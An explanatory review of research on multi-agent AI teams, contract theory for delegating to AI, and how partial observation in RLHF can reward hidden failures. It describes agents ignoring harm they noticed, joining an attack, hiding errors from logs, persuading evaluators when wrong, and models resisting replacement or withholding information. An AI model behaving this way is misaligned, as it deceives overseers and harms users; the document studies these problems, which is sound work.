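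The agents' instructions mattered more. Some of the 90 teams included agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics, which gave the members different aims. The more agents with ordinary prompts a team had, the higher its ethics score and the lower its business score. Shen and colleagues looked for the teams that no other team beat on one score without doing worse on the other. All of these had either only ordinary agents or only agents told to ignore ethics. Adding a few unscrupulous agents to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in its business score, so even a principal who cared only about profit would have had a reason to avoid mixed teams.

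The order in which agents speak may affect outcomes more than the organisation chart does. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that reordering the same roles under the same ethical instructions changed outcomes greatly, because each agent reads what earlier ones wrote.

Shen and colleagues found that adding simple review steps did not close the gap between teams and a lone agent. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested six versions of review on the software tasks. A dedicated reviewer, a fellow coder or the project manager had to approve each piece of work, and was given either ordinary instructions or instructions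 to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably brought teams back to the lone agent's standard.

### Other models

The gap depends heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks was 0.483 with Claude Opus 4.1 but 0.045 with Opus 4.5, released three months later. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training for agents caused the drop. The teams' business advantage also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062, so teams and lone agents scored similarly on both measures, though teams still produced a few very unethical proposals. The sepsis gap fell from 0.154 to 0.007. On the news task, lone agents and teams improved by similar amounts with Opus 4.5, so the gap persisted.

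OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between teams and lone agents. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, which left little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so their teams did worse than lone agents even on business. It's hard to infer from either model whether well-behaved GPT agents would behave worse together.

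The follow-up suggests that better models will not solve the problem for sepsis, although the Opus 4.5 results might suggest that they will. Srinivasan and colleagues compared lone agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did.

| Model | Fewer sepsis cases caught | More misinformation recommended |
|---|---|---|
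| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another. The set-up also matters, since the sepsis gap for Opus 4.1 was about three times as large in the first study.

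Whether the sepsis teams behaved worse or just differently depends on what the principal wants. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within budget means treating at most 14, which misses at least half the cases. Srinivasan and colleagues take the lone agent's choice between these goals as the standard. A principal could object that this choice gives too little weight to the budget, but most hospitals would presumably side with the lone agent. According to the task description, a missed case is fatal, and treating all 100 patients costs $350,000 more than discharging them all, or $12,500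 for each patient with sepsis.

### Different aims or divided information?

Since the agents ran on the same model and had the same overall goal, they had no conflicting incentive like the product head's bonus. The simplest other explanation is that each coder saw too little of the job. To look into this, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing cases, and tried to fix it. In the ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harm in only about 27 per cent of runs, averaged across the models. Agents who noticed sometimes left the problem alone, argued it didn't need fixing, or said it was someone else's job.

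Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Lone agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, averaged over the five models. The difference fell to 3.9 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The adjustment explained most of the gap, but the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so something else may have influenced both the behaviours and the result. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16 per cent of the gap.

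If the coders only lacked information, telling them the overall goal should have solved the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this by having the manager write a safety document before dividing the job and share it with every coder. They also tried a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

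| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document helped, but it didn't lead agents to test the program or notice harm more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within their own part. The lead helped more on the sepsis task, apparently because somebody now had the job of looking at the whole system, but a lead alone hardly helped on the news task. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring them to refer safety concerns to the manager.

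So missing information was not the coders' only problem. If an agent's utility is a summary of its choices under given instructions, then an agent that fixes a fault when working alone but leaves the same fault in a colleague's file has a narrower aim in its team role, set by the role description. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a narrower aim can be sensible, because developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that strays beyond its assignment can also do harm. A principal can at least change this aim by rewriting the instructions, which is much cheaper than changing an employee's pay.

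The result looks like Holmström's problem of moral hazard in teams, but that problem comes from sharing the gains, and these agents received none. Neither experiment measured whether the agents prefer to avoid effort. Offering the team a prize for reaching the target solves Holmström's problem in theory, but might therefore do nothing here.

### Does alignment compose?

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a team of agents that each behave well alone won't necessarily behave well. Their evidence supports this conclusion, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that good behaviour isn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that teams usually behave worse, and the results for Opus 4.5 and the GPT models are evidence against that broader claim. The agents also weren't perfectly aligned when working alone. Opus 4.1 averaged 5.75 out of 7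 for ethics when it answered a consultancy request alone, so a team may amplify faults that its members already have.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that even perfectly aligned systems could form harmful collectives, because much of the harm comes from how systems interact with each other and with institutions. As an example of misalignment outside a laboratory task, he cites the evaluation group METR's 2026 investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents recognised that the attack was unintended but kept taking part.

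Other researchers have also found that teams of agents can be less safe. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user, giving them instructions that sounded harmless but would do damage if followed in that situation. Safety-trained models caused the damage more often in multi-agent systems than when working alone.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models openly harmful requests, either directly or through a second copy of the model that could pass the work on. Delegation made four of the models more likely to carry out the request in full and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, less likely. Only the delegating copy was under added pressure to perform, which may explain some of the increase but can't easily explain the decrease. When one agent delegates to another, a harmful request has to get past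 both, so it is less likely to be carried out if both are inclined to refuse. That safeguard is weaker when the harm only becomes visible once the parts are put together, as in the sepsis and news programs, because no single agent receives a request it would refuse.

Shen and colleagues built each team from copies of one model, as did Srinivasan and colleagues, which may worsen a team's behaviour if the copies share blind spots. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that teams drawn from one model family lost considerably more accuracy than mixed teams. It measured only correct answers, so mixing families might not help ethical behaviour in the same way.

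## What can a principal achieve when it cannot see the agent's actions?

A board that can't watch the product head test a product can still reward a sound product, a clean audit, or both. Its choice greatly affects how much the firm must pay for careful work. Economists worked out the main results for human agents in the 1970s, but they and AI researchers still disagree about how much of the theory applies to machines.

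### The hidden-action model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) set out a simple version of the model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The agent picks one of several actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so it can only promise a payment tⱼ for each outcome j. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. The agent's expected utility from action i is Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ, and the principal's is the average value of the outcome minus the average payment.

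Three constraints limit the payments. The incentive constraint requires that the action the principal wants leave the agent at least as well off as any other action. The participation constraint requires that it also leave the agent at least as well off as turning the job down. Limited liability means no payment can be negative, so the principal can withhold a reward but can't impose a fine.

Suppose the firm scraps the product head's bonus, and the head can test the product carefully at a personal cost of 2. Careful testing cuts the chance of a fault from 0.1 to 0.01. A launch after careful testing is worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6 to the firm before pay, while a launch without it still loses 64. If the board could see whether the head tested carefully, it would pay the head 2 to do so, leaving the firm with 27.6.

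The principal cannot see whether the head takes care, so suppose it pays w only if the product turns out to be sound. The head takes care if 0.99w − 2 is at least 0.9w, so w must be at least 2/0.09, or 22.2. The average payment is then 22, of which only 2 covers the cost of care. The other 20 is an agency rent, which is what an agent receives above the cost of its work because the principal cannot fully observe that work. The rent is large because even a careless head delivers a sound product nine times in ten and so collects most of the money.

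The firm could instead pay the head for passing an audit of the test records. Suppose a careful head passes with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.5. The head now takes care if 0.95w − 2 is at least 0.5w, so the payment only has to be about 4.44.

| What the firm pays for | Payment | Average payment | Rent | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care itself, if visible | 2 | 2 | 0 | 27.6 |
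| A sound product | 22.2 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| A passed audit | 4.44 | 4.22 | 2.22 | 25.4 |
| Both together | 4.08 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 25.8 |

The last column excludes the price of the audit, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 17.8 for one if it would otherwise pay for soundness. The last row assumes that the audit result gives no further information about the product once we know whether the head took care.

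If care costs c, the rent is c/(L − 1), where L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the rewarded event with care divided by its probability without care. L is 1.1 for a sound product, 1.9 for a passed audit and 2.09 for both together. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the agent has only two actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio.

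The rent depends on limited liability as well as on hidden action. Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, apply a textbook model to a user who hires a developer to build an ethically aligned AI system and can't see how hard the developer works at it. If the developer is risk-neutral and payments can be negative, the user does as well as if the effort were visible, because the developer can pay the user a fixed price and keep all the benefits. In the launch example, the head would pay the firm 27.6 and keep the whole result, including a loss of 1,000 one time in a hundred. The head would then take care, but hardly anyone could honour such a contract.

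### Which signals are worth having?

The audit helps because it reveals something about care that the product's fate doesn't. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, turned this idea into a general result. In his model, the agent dislikes risk and chooses a level of effort a, which affects the probability f(x, a) of each outcome x. The principal chooses the agent's share s(x), and the best share satisfies

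G′(x − s)/U′(s) = λ + μ fₐ/f.

G′ and U′ are the principal's and the agent's marginal utilities of money, fₐ is the rate at which f changes with effort, and λ and μ are constants from the participation and incentive constraints. If μ were zero, the two sides would share risk ideally. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive, so the agent earns more than the ideal share after outcomes that extra effort makes more likely, and less after the others.

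This exposes the agent to luck, which is a drawback when the agent dislikes risk. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. In his numerical solution, the repairman makes half the effort he would if the owner could observe it, and the measure of joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

Now suppose both sides also see a signal y, such as an audit result. Holmstrom's informativeness principle is that y is valuable, in the sense that a contract using it can make both sides strictly better off, if and only if it is informative about effort. The signal is uninformative when

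f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

which means that once we know x, y reveals nothing more about effort. A copy of the sales figures would be useless to a board that already has them. But any informative signal is worth something if it is free, however noisy it is, because a small enough adjustment to pay improves incentives while adding almost no risk. The same logic explains why the repairman should earn more, for the same running time, if the part that failed was one he had no control over.

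The principle doesn't give the size of the benefit, so it isn't enough to determine whether an audit is worth its price. Its proof assumes that the agent has a single best level of effort, and that the incentive constraint can be replaced with the condition that a small change in effort gains the agent nothing. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the principle may fail when this replacement isn't valid. But signals that pass a stronger test, called global informativeness, still have positive value in all but exceptional cases.

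Limited liability causes a more practical problem. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, proved that a signal can be informative about effort and still be worthless to a principal who can't impose fines. Suppose the firm pays only for sound products, and investigates after a fault. The investigation clears 90 per cent of careful heads and 30 per cent of careless ones, so it is informative. But the head already gets nothing after a fault, and the firm can't pay less. Rewarding heads who were cleared would favour carelessness, because a careless head has a fault and is then cleared with probability 0.03, compared with 0.009 for a careful head. The investigation might still help the engineers to fix the product.

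### Paying for a second look

Even a useful audit may cost too much to run every time. Holmstrom noted that a principal could save money by checking only after bad outcomes, or at random. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a general version of the choice of when to audit. Its motivating example is a company that sells access to language models and may secretly run a cheaper model than the customer wants, because the customer sees the bill but not the computation.

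In this model, the agent chooses an action and the principal then sees a cheap signal k. The principal can either pay the agent sₖ based on that signal alone, or spend dₖ on an inspection that reveals a more detailed result j and then pay the agent tₖⱼ. It commits in advance to these payments and to which signals will lead to an inspection. It wants to maximise the value of the work minus the average payment and average inspection cost.

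The launch example shows the possible gain. Suppose the firm must pay the head before anyone learns whether the product is sound, and an audit costs 5. The firm can see for free whether the test report is complete, which has probability 0.8 if the head took care and 0.6 otherwise. If the audit result doesn't depend on completeness, given the head's level of care, the cheapest payments that secure care cost the following.

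| Policy | Average payment | Average audit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a complete report, never audit | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Audit every report | 3.30 | 5.00 | 8.30 |
| Audit only complete reports | 3.30 | 4.00 | 7.30 |

In the last two rows, the head earns 4.35 for a complete report that passes the audit. A head with an incomplete report has already lost the payment, so auditing that report would waste money.

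The cost of inspection can also use up the whole surplus from good work. In one example from Saig and colleagues, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, so it creates a surplus of 1. The first signal reveals nothing, and an inspection that reveals everything costs 1. To secure good work, the principal must cover the agent's cost and pay for the inspection, which takes the full 2 and leaves it with nothing. In the ordinary model without inspection, the principal can always keep something by giving the agent a suitable share of the value.

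To estimate the gains in practice, they used existing data on how three older OpenAI models answered 805 prompts. The cheap signal was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each one the human preferred, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This made it worthwhile for the provider to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and left the customer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the best contract without adaptive inspection. These figures depend on the assumption that a preferred answer is worth $2 to the customer.

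On data from a software-repair benchmark, the principal's best policy depended on the cost of testing. When tests were cheap, the principal ran a longer set of tests on code that had passed both initial tests. When they cost more, it ran the longer set only on code that had failed both, presumably because good models rarely fail both, so the principal rarely has to run it. Above a certain cost, the principal stopped inspecting.

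Random inspection could reduce the cost further. The firm could audit one complete report in ten and pay ten times as much for a pass, which leaves the head's incentives unchanged and cuts the average audit cost from 4 to 0.4. Auditing one in a thousand, with a payment of over 4,000, would be cheaper still. There is no best contract, because the firm can always save more by auditing less often and paying more for a pass. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if either the principal can't commit to a probability of inspection or an inspection can never raise the agent's pay.

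Finding the best adaptive contract can be hard even for a computer. Once the principal has decided which signals to inspect, working out the payments is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. But 30 signals allow more than a billion inspection policies. Saig and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Getting within any fixed factor of the best result is also NP-hard. Their proof turns a network into a contract problem. Each link is a way to cheat, each node is a signal, and inspecting a node exposes cheating on the links that touch it. The principal wants to cover every link with as few inspections as possible, which is a well-known hard problem.

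This matters less to a firm with a few signals, which can try every policy, as the researchers did with the question-answering data. They also found a fast method for when the agent has a small, fixed number of actions. Another fast method works when the two evaluations are independent, as with separate random batches of software tests, and the principal wants the agent's most costly action.

### Can one pay a machine?

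The agent in these experiments is a company that wants money. It is also a company in *Contracting for LLM Delegation (2026)*, where it secretly chooses a model and how much text the model may generate while working, and the principal pays it a share of the value. The theory is harder to apply to the model itself, because a contract works as an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents (2026)* treats the strength of that response as something to measure rather than assume.

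The evidence on this is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman found that a sponsor's promise barely changed how well models wrote. But *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models (2026)* describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust-based arrangements, and the models' behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more. Choosing a level of effort in a game is probably easier for a model than trying harder at an essay.

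Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour with scores during training, and the theory applies only partly to these scores. A high score costs the developer no money, so there is no rent to pay, and a score can be as negative as the developer likes, so there is no limited liability. It still matters how informative the measure is. A training score based on whether the product was sound would reward careless work nine times in ten.

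### Gaps in the contract

Scores and contracts are also both incomplete, because nobody can write down everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from an ideal contract that specifies a reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, covering more cases takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties also leave a term open until they know more. The paper describes a counterpart in AI to each of these causes, such as side effects that the designer didn't think of and goals that no known method can teach.

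Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. The product head's contract may not mention shredding test reports, but the head knows how a court would treat that conduct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI systems that can work out such implied terms.

The head knows the implied terms, but also keeps them for fear of dismissal or a lawsuit, and perhaps out of honesty. Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can probably state most of the implied terms of an ordinary job. But a model could still break those terms if nothing in its training made it care about them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a related danger in more capable systems, which might withhold information if they expect their designers to rewrite their reward. They suggest, speculatively, that designers might need to compensate such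 a system for accepting the change.

### How large could agency rents become?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue proxies for what people want, some of them seek influence, and humans gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that agency failures would become far worse than those economists have studied, and argued that anyone who expects this has to make the case for it. Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. He said AI systems could accumulate what they earn, and the main loss would come later, when they had more influence over the future than humans did, though people might be richer by then.

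Rents can be large in the hidden-action model. The rent, c/(L − 1), grows without limit as careful and careless work become harder to tell apart, and a head paid for soundness takes 20 of the 27.6 that a careful launch creates. Competition between agents need not reduce the rent, because a rival who offered to do the job for a payment of 10 would have no reason to take care once hired.

However, a firm that knew the numbers would cancel the launch rather than pay a rent above 27.6, so on average it can't end up worse off than if it had never delegated. Delegation can leave a principal much worse off only if the principal is mistaken about something or the harm comes after the job is over. In Christiano's scenario the harm comes after the job, and the model doesn't cover what agents do with their savings.

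A principal could easily be mistaken about what a very capable AI can do. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and very few have a principal that reasons less well than its agent. Hanson replies that real employers are often unaware of what their staff can do, so economists could add this to their models if it mattered. But the results might then follow almost directly from what the modeller assumed the agent could do.

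Dütting and colleagues describe a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll, in which a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions gets the highest guaranteed payoff by paying the agent a fixed share of the value produced. The agent will switch to an action the principal doesn't know about only if the agent's share, minus its costs, doesn't fall, and this limits how far the principal's share can fall. But the version they present assumes that no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal. A loss of 1,000 that the agent can't share breaks the guarantee, and this is the kind of loss people worry about with AI.

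### Does an AI agent have aims of its own?

If Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) were right that AI misalignment comes entirely from missing information, most of this theory would be unnecessary for AI. A robot that wanted only what its user wanted would have no private cost of care, so c and the rent would both be zero, whatever the user could observe. The user would still have to teach the robot what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing the task well is not, in general, the best way to teach it. In their navigation example, an expert's route showed the robot where the highest reward was but little else, while a route chosen for teaching passed through several good areas.

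Three years later, one of the same researchers gave conflict a larger role. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once an AI's stated reward differs from what people value, the AI and those people are in a strategic game, each trying to do well by its own standard even at the other's expense. They think this is true of routine systems as well as very powerful ones. So even if the designer misstated the reward out of ignorance, the principal then has to deal with an agent that has different aims.

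Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had explicitly given them. The cases they describe in most detail come from simulations in which a model faced replacement or a conflict between goals, so it isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary work. They propose that researchers treat systems of several AI agents as principal-agent problems. They class an AI that secretly works against its principal as moral hazard, and one that hides its aims until release as adverse selection, the economists' term for hidden information before a contract. They want researchers to adapt economic remedies such as reputations, tournaments and audits triggered by unusual behaviour.

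They expect the objection that language models are not rational maximisers. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification and that developers train these agents to optimise something. But an agent trained to maximise one score may not respond to a different reward that a supervisor offers later. They also concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest treating public release as the moment of signing. Their position paper doesn't test whether any of the remedies work on AI agents. In the sepsis experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, teams improved a good deal when one agent became responsible for the whole program, even though nobody offered a reward.

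Unlike an employer, a supervisor of AI agents can also run the same agent on the same task a thousand times and count how often it cuts corners. This would greatly reduce the problem of hidden action, provided the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

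## What happens when the evaluator sees only part of the work?

A supervisor may be able to run an agent a thousand times, but whoever judges the runs rarely sees everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) found that training an AI system on such judgements can favour hidden failures, even if nobody, including the system, intends to deceive.

### What training learns from a partial view

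Developers of ChatGPT and many other assistants use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a model that scores outputs, then train the assistant further to produce outputs that score highly.

In the model of Lang and colleagues, each run of a task is a sequence of states, s, which describes the whole situation at every step. Its return, G(s), is what the run is really worth to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that s′ is what really happened. The run therefore appears to be worth

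G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum covers every sequence s′. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is the average of G over the runs that a policy produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs.

The evaluator prefers run s to run s′ with probability σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the run that looks better. The training program uses the same formula with G in place of G_obs, as if the evaluator had seen everything. Because σ is invertible, the program can infer the difference in apparent return between any two runs from how often the evaluator picks each one. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers G_obs up to a constant and treats the result as G. Training then searches for the policy with the highest J_obs.

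This argument requires that the same run always produces the same observation and that evaluators average over possibilities correctly, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

### A policy that looks better than it is

Suppose a task is worth 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the evaluator reads a log. Policy A succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, and all its failures appear in the log. Policy B succeeds in 70 per cent, and two thirds of its failures do not appear in the log. B's runs are therefore 70 per cent successes, 20 per cent hidden failures and 10 per cent visible failures. An evaluator who takes a clean log to mean success will put B's success rate at 90 per cent and A's at 80, so training selects B even though A succeeds more often.

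A partial view doesn't always reverse the ranking. If B hid less than a third of its failures, it would look worse than A, and training would correctly select A.

An evaluator who knows how often B hides a failure values B correctly. B produces a clean log in 90 per cent of runs, and 7/9 of those runs are successes. Valuing each clean log at 7/9 gives the correct average, 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, even though the evaluator never finds out which runs failed. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, J_obs equals J for any policy the evaluator knows exactly, if the evaluator also knows how the environment works and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They call this case unrealistic. An evaluator with that much knowledge could calculate the policy's average return without reading any logs.

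Normally the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced a log, so it has to value all clean logs alike. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to success when a log is clean. Policy A then appears to be worth 0.8q and policy B 0.9q, so B looks better whenever q is above zero, because it produces more clean logs.

### A policy that pays to be believed

Policy C works like A but follows each success with a long report proving it. Writing and reading the report reduces the value of each success by 0.1, so C's true value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

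| | True value (J) | Apparent value if q = 1 | Apparent value if q = 7/9 | Apparent value if the evaluator knows each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all failures visible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| B: hides most failures | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: proves each success | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The trusting evaluator's feedback leads to B, and the more doubtful evaluator's leads to C. The feedback favours B when q is above 0.8 and C when it is below, so no fixed level of trust leads to A. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case in which training would miss the best policy however the evaluator chose between observations.

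They define the two failures by splitting the evaluator's error on each run into overestimation and underestimation:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its J are both lower. For the trusting evaluator, average overestimation is 0.2 under B and zero under A, so B shows deceptive inflation relative to A. The doubtful evaluator values A's successes at 7/9 instead of 1, an average underestimation of 0.8 × 2/9 = 0.18. C eliminates that error but lowers J by 0.08, so C shows overjustification relative to A. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do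 next.

Their main theorem assumes that each run determines what the evaluator sees. Under this assumption, if one policy maximises J_obs but not J, and another maximises J but not J_obs, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so this difference is larger for the first. The first policy must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

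*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. An inferior policy can rank first only if it gains at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value. B gains 0.2 from error and loses 0.1 in true value. But one can't identify a bad policy just by checking whether the evaluator overestimates it. Lang and colleagues describe a policy that the evaluator overestimates but is still the best available, and another that the evaluator underestimates although a better one exists.

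### One log file, two failures

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user, and may then try to install another package. The package adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the second installation so that any error stays out of the log, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further r.

If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator puts probability p on a hidden failure and 1 − p on the agent having stopped after the drivers. Silence then appears to be worth 1 − p(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth −4. Silence looks better whenever p is below 5/(5 + r), and training then favours hiding errors. If r is 5, for instance, this happens whenever the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below one half.

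More suspicion prevents the hiding but can cause overjustification. Suppose the package has only a 10 per cent chance of working, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. If r is 1 and p is 0.9, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure. Trying the installation and logging everything is worth −2.5 on average. Since the evaluator can see what happened in the logged attempt, training leads the agent to try the installation even though it will probably fail. In small simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the threshold given by the formula.

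### Can a model of the evaluator's beliefs recover the true return?

The training program might do better if it accounted for how the evaluator interprets what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for their belief that the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

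This doesn't always work. In the clean-log example, let a be the value of a success with a clean log and b the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure set at zero. If the program knows that q is 7/9, the feedback on clean logs tells it that

(7/9)a + (2/9)b = 7/9.

The true values, a = 1 and b = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0 and b = 3.5. An agent trained on the second pair would do best by failing every time and hiding it. More comparisons measure the same average more precisely, so they can't rule out the second pair.

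Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes to the return the ambiguity, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The matrix Γ sums the rewards of single states into returns for whole runs, so im Γ contains the returns that some set of rewards could produce. They prove that a return function fits unlimited feedback exactly when it equals the true one plus a member of the ambiguity and a constant. The program can therefore recover the true return, up to that constant, only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

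Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the program is told that a failure is worth the same whether or not anyone sees it, then b = 0 and a must be 1. Variation in the evaluator's beliefs can also remove it. Suppose hidden failures tend to take longer, so the evaluator puts the chance of success at 7/9 after a quick clean log and at 1/2 after a slow one. The slow logs add a second equation, a/2 + b/2 = 1/2, and only the true values satisfy both. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which two hidden states look identical but tend to last different lengths of time.

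Lang and colleagues show that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. What counts as small depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs vary. In the example with quick and slow logs, a program that takes the belief after a quick log to be 0.8 instead of 7/9 infers that a hidden failure is worth 0.04. If the belief after a slow log were 3/4 instead of 1/2, the same mistake would make a hidden failure seem worth 0.33.

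They also tried the idea in four small simulations, giving the program the evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary training led to a wrong action in all four, while the program that knew the beliefs chose the best action in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained in that case. In another example, they show that a program that knows the beliefs can settle on a return function that leads to worse behaviour than ordinary training would.

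### What has changed since 2024?

The 2024 theorem still holds, but later work has changed how the model represents the evaluator's beliefs. The original model requires the evaluator to assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, which nobody does. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, such as "the installation worked", and that a run's return is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The program can recover the return if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs, across all observations, can reproduce the true features of every possible run. With only one kind of clean log, the evaluator's belief always mixes success and hidden failure in the ratio 7 to 2, so no weighted sum gives a hidden failure alone.

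Lang and Forré also prove that the program doesn't need the evaluator's actual list of features, which nobody could write down. It can use a broader model if that model can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. These requirements partly conflict, because a broader model has more unknowns for the feedback to settle. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

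Experiments with language models show that evaluators can overestimate or underestimate the value of work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers also trained models only on whether their answers were correct or their programs passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators tended to say they were unsure because the explanations were unconvincing, which is the kind of underestimation that policy C makes sacrifices to avoid.

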